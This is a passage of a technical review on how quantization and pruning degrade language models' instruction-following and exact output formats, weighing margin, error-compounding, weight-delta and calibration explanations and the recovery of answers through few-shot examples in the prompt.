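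Differences in scoring explain part of the contrast. The written-twice format requires both the right form and the right answer, whereas IFEval does not score whether the content is correct. Many IFEval constraints also accept a wide range of responses. For example, any text above 300 words meets a 300-word minimum, but only one string satisfies the written-twice format.

Repetition may also be unusually difficult. In an earlier experiment, Wang and Bagci compared six output formats, including double brackets and a required final word, in two models. Repetition was the most fragile format in both. Even an undamaged Mistral-7B produced the right sum for only 25% of simple additions when it had to write the answer twice. JSON has more fixed characters to get right but withstands more damage, and four registered tests based on the undamaged model's confidence did not explain why.

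An average over IFEval's 25 constraint types can hide the loss of a few. The two types closest to the written-twice format are repeating the request before answering and giving two responses separated by asterisks. If the types are about equally common, a model that completely lost the ability to follow both would lose at most 8 points of instruction-level accuracy, and losing JSON output as well would lower accuracy by at most another 4.

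The available results fit this explanation. Scores fell further on JSON output than on IFEval in Dhoka and colleagues' models and in Salim and colleagues' 8B model. But Salim and colleagues, Ning and colleagues, and Martra report only IFEval totals. Pass rates for each constraint type, before and after compression, would show whether models lose exact formats but still meet the constraints that almost any text satisfies.

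## Proposed causes and the evidence for each

Four explanations could account for the order in which a compressed model loses its abilities: small margins between right and wrong outputs, errors that compound over long outputs, the small change that instruction tuning makes to the weights, and calibration on text without instructions. All four could be true at once, and no study has settled how much each contributes. Wang and Bagci tested the first two, but on short answers rather than IFEval. The other two are closer to conjecture for instruction-following, because most of the evidence for them comes from research on other questions.

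### Small margins

Suppose a model gives "Tokyo" a log-probability of −0.1 and the next most likely answer, "Kyoto", −4.1, a margin of 4. Damage that shifts the margin by 1 won't change this answer, but it can change one with a margin of 0.5.

Wang and Bagci derive a formula from this idea. Let $m$ be the margin of one answer in the undamaged model. Damage at dose $d$ changes it by $\sigma(d)\,\xi$, where $\sigma(d)$ is the typical size of the disturbance and $\xi$ is a random number whose distribution is the same at every dose. The answer stays correct as long as

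$$m+\sigma(d)\,\xi>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \xi>-\frac{m}{\sigma(d)}.$$

The chance of survival therefore depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma(d)$. If the answers in a task have a typical margin $\mu$, the share of the task's score that remains is $c(d)=G(\mu/\sigma(d))$ for some function $G$.

Their earlier fit described the same share as $c(d)=\exp(-n\,h(d))$, with a fragility exponent $n$ for the task and a strength $h(d)$ for the damage. Both descriptions hold only if

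$$-\log G\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma(d)}\right)=n\,h(d).$$

Taking logarithms of both sides makes the left a function of the difference $\log\mu-\log\sigma(d)$ and the right a sum, $\log n+\log h(d)$. A continuous function of a difference can split into separate terms like this only if it is a straight line. Calling its slope $-\beta$ gives

$$n\propto\mu^{-\beta},\qquad h(d)\propto\sigma(d)^{\beta}.$$

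If the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, $\sigma^2$, then $\beta=2$. Halving the margin multiplies the exponent by $2^2=4$, so when damage leaves a secure task with 0.80 of its score, a task with half the margin keeps $0.80^4=0.41$.

The measured values fit this fairly well. Across eight models, the estimates of $\beta$ range from 0.74 to 3.07, with a median of 1.95. The margin explains a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. It also predicts fragility better than the undamaged model's accuracy does in six of seven models, so the tendency of hard tasks to fail first doesn't fully explain the pattern. But Wang and Bagci ran this analysis on data they had already seen. They registered a follow-up test on two new models but report no outcome.

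The power law can only be approximate. If $\xi$ is normally distributed, an answer survives 98% of the time when its margin is twice the disturbance, 84% when the two are equal and 69% when the margin is half the disturbance. The first halving of the margin multiplies $-\log c$ by 7.5 and the second by only 2.1, which correspond to $\beta$ values of 2.9 and 1.1. A median near 2 may therefore be an average of $\beta$ values that change with the margin.

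The evidence is weaker for individual answers, where the mechanism should operate. When models had to write answers to questions about capitals and science, an item's original margin barely predicted whether compression would remove it (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). The margin was a better predictor when models chose from listed options, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 for the science questions. This may be because Wang and Bagci measured the margins by comparing listed options.

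Answers that are rare in Dolma, a large open collection of training text, failed earlier than common ones, even among items with similar margins. Something besides the measured margin evidently protects common facts.

If this explanation is correct, models should stop following exact templates at lower levels of compression than loose constraints. This is plausible but untested, because IFEval has no list of wrong answers from which to compute a margin. A constraint such as a 300-word minimum also has no single right answer, since thousands of different responses satisfy it.

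### Errors that compound over long outputs

If all $L$ tokens of an output must be correct, and the model gets each one correct with probability $r$ independently of the others, the whole output is correct with probability $r^L$. For a 100-token output, this probability is 90% when $r = 0.999$ but only 37% when $r = 0.99$.

This would help explain why perplexity can look normal in a model that fails at exact formats. Lowering the probability of each required token from 99.9% to 99% raises perplexity on those tokens from about 1.001 to 1.010, an increase of less than 1%.

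Compounding should affect some IFEval constraints more than others. A model has many chances to make a mistake when it must repeat a long request word for word or avoid commas. If a response has 20 places where a comma would be natural and the model avoids it 99% of the time at each, it passes 82% of the time. A word limit mainly requires the model to stop soon enough.

The formula is a rough guide even where every token can affect whether the output meets the constraint. Errors are not independent, since a damaged model that starts repeating itself gets many tokens wrong together. A wrong word in an ordinary sentence also often has no effect on whether the constraint is met.

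Wang and Bagci tested a version of this explanation on their answer formats. It wrongly predicts that JSON, which has more fixed tokens, fails before the written-twice format. In a registered test, they measured the margin between the right token and the most likely wrong one at each decisive position, then combined these margins over the output. The combined margin correlated with fragility at 0.459, below their threshold of 0.65, and ordered the formats correctly in only three of seven models. Output length alone correlated at 0.363. Within a single format, the token margins showed almost no correlation (−0.034), while the margin of the answer itself correlated at 0.796.

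Two further tests also failed. One used the margin of the complete formatted output, and the other used only the first copy of the answer and the punctuation after it. A fourth measure, which combined the answer margin with how much the format instruction raised the probability of the required output, was partly successful. It reached 0.671 and gave the right order in four of six models. Formats that the instruction makes only slightly more likely may therefore be more fragile, which would be closer to a failure of instruction-following than to an accumulation of small errors.

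Other results on output length are mixed. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) quantized several models to 2 bits with a method that rounds small groups of weights together. The models kept about 90% of their average score on seven question-answering tasks. On tasks with longer generated answers, such as mathematics and code, Phi-4-mini kept 51% and Llama-3.1-8B 62%. Phi-4-mini still kept about 83% of its question-answering score after subtracting the chance score of roughly 29%, so guessing does not explain the gap. Compounding errors would fit these results, but a mixture-of-experts Qwen model kept 100% of its generation score at the same bit width.

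Long answers can be more robust than short ones. In a hardware-fault study that Wang and Bagci recomputed, models that wrote out their reasoning withstood the faults better than models that answered the same questions directly. Gromov and colleagues' MMLU result with written-out reasoning is consistent with this. Reasoning steps do not need exact wording, so a longer answer adds fewer points of failure than tokens.

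The number of steps in a calculation seems to matter more than the length of its answer. In Wang and Bagci's addition problems, each additional number to add made the task more fragile in all 20 comparisons, although the answer was still a single number. Small errors may therefore compound inside the network as well as over the written output.

### Instruction tuning as a small change to the weights

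If instruction tuning changes the base model's weights only slightly, compression might erase that change and leave the base model's knowledge in place. A compressed instruct model would then behave like a compressed base model, as Martra's pruned 1B model did on IFEval. But general damage could produce the same result, and Martra's model had also lost its knowledge.

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the change in eight pairs of base and instruct models. (This is not the Wang of Wang and Bagci.) The measure is

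$$\epsilon=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Model | Relative change, $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 |
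| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 |

The changes are small, at 0.6% to 15.6% of the size of the weights, but widespread. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 291 weight tensors differed between the two versions.

However, even a small instruction-tuning change can survive rounding errors larger than itself. If the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve, simple 4-bit rounding produces an error of about 0.10 on the same scale. That error is more than twice the size of the instruction-tuning change in Llama-3.1-8B and nearly seven times the size of the change in Qwen2.5-7B, yet both models keep almost all of their IFEval score at 4 bits. Rounding errors probably point in nearly random directions, so they add noise to the instruction-tuning change without cancelling it.

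Models with smaller changes don't consistently lose more either. In 2:4 pruning tests by Ning and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B kept 63% of its prompt-level IFEval accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B 53%, although Qwen's change is only a third as large as Llama's. In 4-bit tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B lost much of its IFEval score despite having the largest change in the table. Its small size may explain that loss, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

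One of Wang's experiments does fit the explanation. Wang let the two versions of a model share transformer blocks to save memory when a computer runs both, so one version ran with blocks from the other. In five of the eight pairs, that version kept at least 94% of its score on each of four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Such tests evidently depend little on the difference between the versions. None of the four measures instruction-following, so the experiment does not show how sharing blocks affected that ability.

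Knowledge and instruction-following are not fully separate. Instruction tuning also raised MMLU scores by 5 to 9 points in the two Llama-3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B, so erasing the change it made would lower some knowledge scores too.

#### Where the change lies

Where the weights change may matter more than how much they change. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that post-training changed MLP weights considerably more than attention weights in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It also links instruction-following to sparse groups of neurons. If that is right, width pruning could do disproportionate harm by removing a few of those neurons, whereas rounding would disturb all of them slightly.

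The effects of instruction tuning also seem to appear late in the network. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version. The two produce similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their activations differ in the later layers on IFEval prompts. Depth pruning that removes late layers might therefore harm instruction-following before other abilities.

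Wang and Bagci found some evidence that late layers affect the order in which tasks fail, though not for instructions. In the three models with enough measurable tasks, removing a run of layers near the end made tasks fail in a different order than adding noise did. The correlation between the two orders ranged from −0.04 to 0.54, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 between different kinds of random damage.

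The change does not seem to occupy a small, separate part of each weight matrix. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that most of the changes in the instruct versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B had full or nearly full rank, so they could not be reduced to a few independent directions. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that updates from reinforcement learning alter relatively few weights but still have nearly full rank. These findings are compatible with Wang's, because a tensor counts as changed even if most of its entries stay the same.

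#### Dropping most of the change at random

DARE provides the strongest evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a fragile change to a model's weights. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced the method for combining fine-tuned models. It subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, sets a random fraction $p$ of the differences to zero, multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, and adds the result back to the base weights. Removing 90% or even 99% of the differences left the models' performance about the same.

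The multiplication makes this possible because it keeps the expected value of each difference the same. With $p=0.9$, one difference in ten survives and is multiplied by ten. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains that the resulting errors nearly cancel when averaged over so many weights, so the loss is almost unchanged.

DARE drops some of the changes made by fine-tuning and leaves the base weights intact, whereas pruning removes whole weights. If tuning moves a weight from 0.200 to 0.203, dropping the difference returns it to 0.200, but pruning the weight sets it to 0. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports that dropping the fine-tuned weights themselves caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

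Pruning probably harms instruction-following mainly by disrupting the base network that instruction tuning depends on, rather than by deleting the small weight changes that tuning made. It may also weaken those changes, since it removes some of them without enlarging the others. No study has separated these two effects, for instance by pruning a base model and then adding the full instruction-tuning changes to the remaining weights.

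### Calibration on ordinary text

Calibration text without instructions could make the weights used for instructions look unimportant. GPTQ's objective, the average squared error in a layer's output, shows how. Sukthanker and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \mathrm{Tr}\!\left[(W-\hat W)\,H\,(W-\hat W)^{\top}\right],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\!\left[xx^{\top}\right],$$

where $W$ and $\hat W$ are the original and compressed weights and $x$ is the layer's input on the calibration text. An error in a weight costs little if the input that it multiplies is usually close to zero.

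Suppose one input is active mainly when a prompt contains a format constraint, with an average squared value of 0.01 on web text and 1 on instructions. For the same change to the matching weights, calibration on web text would then estimate an output error 100 times smaller than calibration on instructions would. Because $H$ for a mixture of texts is the weighted average of their separate matrices, replacing 10% of the web text with instructions would raise the input's average squared value nearly elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.109. If this explanation is right, a small share of instructions should help considerably.

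The Gemma comparison supports the premise, since instruction tuning had visible effects on IFEval prompts but not on web text. It is harder to establish whether this makes instruction-following fragile.

#### What calibration text changes

In an early study, Williams and Aletras (2024) compared sources of calibration data. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), summarizing the results in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, report that accuracy varied with the task and model, that pruning was more sensitive to the choice of source than 4-bit quantization was, and that average differences between sources were often small. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) notes that Williams and Aletras used only sources of pretraining text. Bandari and colleagues (2024) later added task data, including worked examples and written-out reasoning. According to Salim and colleagues,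 Ji and colleagues (2025) found that calibration text similar to a model's own training data can improve pruning.

Calibrating on more specialized text sometimes has a large effect. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), calibrating on code instead of C4 raised a pruned model's HumanEval score by 60%. But in *Frequency Matters* (2026), the choice of calibration text made little difference when Wanda removed 25% of the weights. GSM8K scores were 78.1 before pruning and between 74.4 and 76.9 afterward, across five categories of text, each selected in two ways, and mathematical text was no better than general text.

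Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of calibration data mattered more at 2 bits than at 4. They calibrated six models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on either 200 general documents or a mixture of 128 general documents and 80 from the training sets of multiple-choice tests. At 2 bits, the mixture raised the average score on ten tasks by 1.83 percentage points with SignRound V2, a method that adjusts its rounding over many iterations. At 4 bits, the average change was below 0.1 points for each of the four methods they tested.

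The gain was mostly limited to tasks like those in the mixture. In five of the models, scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag rose by an average of 3.86 points, while scores on five unrelated tasks rose by 0.20. Calibration text therefore seems to protect performance on particular kinds of task rather than the model's overall ability.

Correct answers in the calibration text contributed little. When Jiang and colleagues marked wrong answers as correct, about 90% of the gain remained. Adding science questions from ARC and OpenBookQA raised MMLU scores by 1.5 points more than adding MMLU's own training questions did. Calibration may therefore preserve how a model handles multiple-choice questions more than it preserves specific facts. However, some evaluation questions also appeared in the calibration files, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much this raised the scores.

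Sukthanker and colleagues found that in models compressed to 2 bits, calibration text affected generation far more than question answering. Instruction-following also requires generation, so it might be similarly sensitive to calibration text in severely compressed models.

#### Tests that bear on instructions

Jiang and colleagues ran IFEval with four quantization methods to see whether their calibration mixture also helped on more distant tasks. They conclude that these tests do not establish that the benefit transfers broadly. The mixture contained multiple-choice questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether calibrating on prompts with word limits or required formats would help.

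The earlier pruning results also weigh against this explanation, but not decisively. Salim and colleagues found that IFEval scores and the share of degenerate answers hardly depended on the pruning data, but they used only 32 examples from each dataset and no varied instructions. The rough comparison between C4 and Alpaca showed little difference either.

Instruction-following can also fail when a method uses no calibration text. Martra chose which neurons to prune using only the weights, and the pruned instruct model still lost its advantage over the base model. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, short-answer tasks failed in much the same order whether compression was calibrated on C4 or the damage was random, which involves no calibration text.

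However, Llama-3.2-1B lost much less of its IFEval score with NF4, which needs no calibration text, than with AWQ or GPTQ, which suggests that calibration may contribute to the loss. The figures come from different studies, so calibration may not be the reason for the difference. Overall, the evidence suggests that calibration text can affect how much of an ability survives, particularly below 4 bits, but that instruction-following can collapse even without calibration on ordinary text.

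Importance scores also become outdated as pruning proceeds. Salim and colleagues ranked the remaining heads and neurons again after pruning, and the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. A method that removes half the structures in one step relies on scores calculated for a network that behaved differently. This could add to the damage at high pruning ratios, whatever calibration text is used.

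### Attention heads and repair inside the network

To follow an instruction such as "include the word harbor twice", a model must retrieve a word from its prompt. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention heads that perform a simpler kind of retrieval. Its prompts resemble "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Ana".

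Retrieval heads attend to the right name and raise its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, so Gupta and colleagues measured a margin of the kind described above. They damaged the retrieval heads and divided the effect on this margin into parts:

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

Here $H$ is the loss in the final margin and $D$ is the contribution lost from the damaged heads. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict and do so less when retrieval weakens. $B$ is the combined response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is a correction for the final normalization step.

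The rest of the network often compensates for damage to the retrieval heads, but less in larger models. When the heads' contribution fell by 0.5 logits in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the other parts restored about 0.55, leaving the margin slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same reduction lowered the margin by 0.38 logits. Simulated 4-bit quantization of the retrieval heads showed a similar trend, with the share of the damage that reached the output rising overall from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest.

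Pruning can remove the backup heads along with the retrieval heads. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of all attention heads, choosing some sets at random and others because they contained unusually many of the top retrieval heads. With the retrieval-heavy sets switched off, the network still compensated for some of the damage, but less in larger models. The random sets showed no steady trend with model size. Backup heads still helped even in the 12B model, where preventing selected ones from adjusting increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

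These results may still be consistent with the surveys, in which larger models usually keep more of their IFEval score. Gupta and colleagues compared models with similar amounts of internal damage, but the same compression setting may cause less damage in a larger model. In two mid-sized Pythia models, 4-bit quantization of 40 and 170 retrieval heads removed less than 0.5 logits of their contribution. Before any damage, the right name also led by about 4 logits or more at every size, so a loss of 0.4 would usually leave it ahead.

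The link to instruction-following remains conjecture because the Pythia models had no instruction tuning, the prompts contained no instructions, and the simulated compression did not damage the copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an unlucky pattern of damage could impair one ability more than others, but they leave open whether this explains the uneven losses in practice. Luck is probably not the main factor for short answers, because different kinds of random damage made the tasks fail in nearly the same order in Wang and Bagci's experiments.

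## Restoring answers with examples in the prompt

Few-shot examples, which are worked examples in the prompt, don't change a model's weights, but they might still help a compressed model because they show the form of an answer instead of describing it. To obey "reply with the name of the city only", a model has to connect those words with a short reply. If the prompt contains two questions answered "Oslo" and "Lima", the model can get the form right by continuing the pattern.

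Base models can often learn from examples in the prompt without instruction tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models*, note that learning from examples needs no further training, whereas instruction-following depends on instruction tuning and usually has to work without examples. Examples should therefore help a compressed model that can still produce the right content but no longer puts it in the right form. They should do little for a model that can no longer produce the content, or for one too damaged to continue a pattern.

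### Answers that a pruned model recognizes but does not write

Wen and colleagues give the most detailed evidence in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They used Wanda, calibrated on English web text, to remove 50% of the weights in Qwen3-8B. They tested the pruned model on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering set, with 200 questions in each of nine languages. Each prompt contains the words "Answer in a few words", a question and the passage it is about, so the test measures reading more than recall.

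The study covers several languages because the same pruning harms some much more than others. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili.

Wen and colleagues selected the questions that the unpruned model answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. The pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The average was 28%, compared with 39% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

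These shares somewhat overstate the damage. In English, the pruned model stopped writing 12% of the selected answers, but its overall accuracy barely changed, so it probably also got some questions right that the original had missed. Any small disturbance can turn borderline answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Scores also depend on how strict the scoring is. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The scoring program checks whether the response contains the reference answer, so it marked the second answer wrong, although 1427 is in the fifteenth century. The pruned model had become less precise, and an example of a precise answer in the prompt might reverse this kind of change.

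Guessing does not explain why accuracy fell more for open answers than for multiple choice. Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the accuracy that the format could lose, which gave 0.21 for open answers and 0.05 for multiple choice. The second figure fits a correction for chance, because accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, or 3.2 of the 65 points above the 25% expected from guessing. When the prompt listed the options but the model still had to write its answer, the drop was 0.10. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer hardly changed the results.

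### Searching beyond the most probable answer

The models in these tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a small change in the probabilities can replace the whole answer. When the pruned model still recognized an answer but no longer wrote it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. For questions that the unpruned model had also failed, the median rank was 17.

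If the right answer ranks only a few places below the model's top choice, a wider search should find it. Wen and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at every step, and random sampling of ten answers. They counted a success if any candidate was right. The table gives the pruned model's results on 100 questions per language.

| Language | Greedy | Any of 5 beams | Any of 10 samples |
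|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Arabic | 36% | 49% | 57% |
| Swahili | 39% | 55% | 74% |

Across all nine languages, pruning lowered accuracy under greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model still assigned some probability to nearly all the answers that the original could produce.

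This helps diagnose the problem but does not yet fix it, because picking the right answer out of ten requires already knowing it. Sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures under greedy decoding, compared with 19.5% of the unpruned model's. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the pruned model's failures include easier questions that the unpruned model got right.

### One example in the prompt

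Adding an example to the prompt is a more practical remedy. Wen and colleagues added one solved question in the same language, with its own passage, and reported the accuracy gap between the unpruned and pruned models for five languages. The last column below is the unpruned model's score minus the remaining gap.

| Language | Gap, no example | Gap, one example | Unpruned, one example | Pruned, one example |
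|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 56.0 | 52.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 | 64.0 | 56.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 23.5 |

The example closed more than 90% of the gap in Arabic and about three quarters of it in Russian and Swahili. With 200 questions per language, the smaller changes in Bengali and Telugu could be due to chance. All questions in a language used the same example, so the results do not show how much the choice of example matters.

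A gap can shrink for two reasons. If $O_0$ and $O_1$ are the original model's scores without and with the example, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the compressed model's, the reduction is

$$(O_0-C_0)-(O_1-C_1)=(C_1-C_0)-(O_1-O_0).$$

The gap narrows if the compressed model gains more than the original does, but also if the original gets worse.

The example seems to have helped the pruned model in all three languages for which the search experiment gives greedy scores, and seeing the expected form seems to have helped the original model too in Arabic and Russian. This conclusion rests on an estimate that is not in the paper. It uses the greedy scores for $C_0$, the pruned model's score without an example, and adds the gap without an example to get $O_0$, the original model's score. By this estimate, the example raised the Arabic score by about 30 points in the pruned model and 18 in the original. In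 Swahili, it raised the pruned model's score by about 12 points and lowered the original's by about 5. The estimate is rough because the search experiment used half as many questions and longer passages.

Wen and colleagues take the result as evidence that pruning makes answers rank lower without erasing them, but they caution that the example may help by clarifying the expected format or style. The two readings are compatible, since an example that makes short, precise answers more probable would also move "Around 1427" back above "the 15th century". This possible effect of format is a confounding factor in a study of knowledge, but it is the main point of interest for instruction-following, because "Answer in a few words" is itself an instruction, and the pruned model may have needed an example to follow it properly.

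Qwen3-8B also received its prompts as plain text to continue, without its chat template. Mistral and Phi-3-mini used their templates and lost the ability to write answers at least as often as Qwen3-8B, but the published results for prompts with one example cover only Qwen3-8B.

### Cases where recovery fails

Adding the example to the prompt closed only a quarter of the gap in Bengali. Sampling recovered only 12% of the failures from greedy decoding in Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. Wen and colleagues suggest that pruning did more damage in Bengali and Telugu, perhaps because the tokenizer splits their words into many pieces.

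Another limit appears in Qwen3 models smaller than 8B, where pruning harmed multiple choice at least as much as open answers. The 8B and 14B models lost at most 2% on multiple choice. This pattern does not hold for all small models, since Phi-3-mini shows a large gap between writing answers and recognizing them.

Calibrating with text in all nine languages instead of English alone raised both multiple-choice and open accuracy, but the difference between them stayed at about 44 points.

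Examples also do little when the format of the answers was not the problem. Ning and colleagues tested models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model generates no text, with no examples and with three. 2:4 pruning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 10.9 points without examples and 14.9 with them, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 11.9 points without examples and 9.3 with them. Across the six models they tested, the loss was larger with examples in three, smaller in two and the same in one.

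### Earlier work on learning from examples

Researchers had noticed by 2023 that pruned models remain good at using their prompts. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six base models of up to 33 billion parameters and compared their performance on tasks that depend on stored facts and tasks that depend on the prompt. The table gives the highest sparsity at which four of these models, on average, stayed within 5% of their original accuracy.

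| Task | Source of the answer | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | stored facts | 30% |
| WebQuestions | stored facts | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | passage or stored facts | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with evidence | passage or stored facts | 60% |
| DisentQA | passage that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Linear classification | 32 examples | 60% |
| Two-layer network | 32 examples | 60% |
| Decision tree | 32 examples | 70% |

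In the last three tasks, each example is a list of four whole numbers with a label. The model has to infer the rule that assigns the labels, and world knowledge doesn't help it do so.

All the question-answering prompts, even those without a passage, included one solved example. An example can show a model how to write an answer, but it does not supply the fact it needs. Recall still declined early, so a missing format is unlikely to be the main cause.

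The classification results look stronger than they are, because guessing between two labels is right half the time. A model that falls from 75% to 71% loses only 5% of its accuracy, but about 15% of its advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while one small, general mechanism can learn from many kinds of examples.

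The later results from Qwen3-8B fit the same pattern. Its questions also came with passages. At 50% pruning, it lost almost nothing in English even without an example, but in Arabic and Swahili it came close to the unpruned model only when the prompt included an example. *Compressing LLMs* (2023), which mainly tested Vicuna, an instruct model, similarly found that compression damaged stored knowledge but that the compressed models did well when the prompt supplied it.

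#### Examples at two bits

Liu and colleagues quantized the original LLaMA base models with GPTQ and tested them on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with and without examples in the prompt.

| Model | MMLU, none | MMLU, five | BBH, none | BBH, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2-bit | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 13B, 2-bit | 4.9 | 14.8 | 4.2 | 18.1 |
| 30B, 2-bit | 3.7 | 26.1 | 3.8 | 25.3 |
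| 65B, 2-bit | 9.0 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 30B, 16-bit | 53.7 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 39.4 |

Five examples in the prompt raised the 2-bit 30B model's MMLU score from 3.7 to 26.1. This rise has been cited as evidence that examples can greatly improve a low-bit model, but the examples restored the form of the answer and almost none of the knowledge. The model could score 3.7 without examples only if it usually failed to give a valid option. Guessing among the four options gives 25, so its score with examples is about what it would get by naming options at random. After correction for chance, the model with five examples keeps about 3% of the original model's score.

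The 7B model did not recover even the form of an answer. Its perplexity was 3,938, compared with 25 for the 30B model, so it was probably too damaged to continue a pattern. Worked examples in the prompt also didn't restore the 2-bit 30B model's mathematical ability. It scored 0.2 on GSM8K, compared with 34.7 for the original model.

At 4 bits, examples had little accuracy to restore. The 30B model matched the original on MMLU without examples and was 1.1 points behind with five. *Compensate Quantization Errors+* (2024) reports similar results for Vicuna-13B with both weights and activations stored in 4 bits. With DuQuant, one of the better methods, the model was 3.3 points behind the original on MMLU without examples and 3.7 behind with five. With Atom, five examples narrowed the gap from 13.5 points to 10.8.

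In *OneBit*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) compressed a 7B model to about one bit per weight and printed sample answers from it. When asked to list several Windows operating systems, the model repeated a paragraph about Windows 10. When it was given five solved biology questions and a sixth to answer, they judged that it showed an ability to follow instructions even before fine-tuning. This contrast fits the idea that examples help with form, but the biology task was also easier, requiring a single letter instead of a list, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the examples. There is also only one sample of each task.

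#### Prompts without examples

Adding text to the prompt can help a compressed model even if the text contains no examples. In an illustration from *Compress, Then Prompt* (2023), a LLaMA-7B model with 62.5% of its weights removed gave off-topic answers. Its answers improved after the researchers added a request to check their accuracy, so the model could still respond to some instructions. The paper went on to train prompts instead of writing them by hand.

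In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) used trained prompts to test whether compression erases knowledge or only "displaces" it. A trained prompt is a sequence of vectors placed before the input and adjusted by training while the model's weights stay fixed. Their method trains two prompts and uses whichever one the input attends to more. It raised a 3-bit Llama-7B's average accuracy on nine tasks from 57.6% to 58.8%, slightly more than light fine-tuning did. Gains in pruned models were smaller.

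They take this as strong support for displacement. A gain of about one point is weak evidence for it, because a prompt trained on 41 million tokens may also teach the model something new. The single example in Arabic produced a much larger gain, but in a test where the passage supplied the facts.

### Examples and IFEval-style constraints

All these experiments measure question answering, classification or reasoning. There appears to be no published test of whether few-shot examples help a compressed model meet IFEval-style constraints.

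The results for short answers may not carry over to other instructions. An example can show a model what JSON, lower case or a title in double angle brackets looks like. It helps less with "use the word harbor twice" or "write fewer than 80 words", because the keyword or the number changes with each request. A model that merely copies the example might repeat its keyword or match its length. Prompts with several constraints make this harder, since an example would have to show the same combination.

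A higher IFEval score would also be ambiguous, because a model shown only lower-case examples can answer in lower case without using the instruction. A useful experiment would compare three prompts for the same request: one without examples, one with examples that obey the same constraint, and one with examples that obey a different constraint. If the model follows the examples even when they conflict with the request, it is copying them rather than following the instruction. Running the original model on the same prompts would show how much of any gain is specific to the compressed model.

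Examples in the prompt are most likely to work for short answers with a fixed template, because Wang and Bagci found that most responses that broke the template still contained the right answer.

### What a few-shot score leaves out

Many benchmark scores for compressed models come from prompts with examples. *D^2Prune* (2026), for instance, tests pruned LLaMA-2 models on GSM8K with five solved problems in the prompt. It describes this as evaluating reasoning in real-world scenarios, but people rarely give an assistant five solved problems before asking a question.

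A few-shot score measures what a model can do when the prompt shows the form of the answer. In Swahili, pruning lowered the score by 23.5 points without examples but only 5.5 points with one, so testing only with an example would have missed most of this loss. Testing only without examples can lead to the opposite mistake, because a model can seem to have lost knowledge that it can still express after seeing the format.

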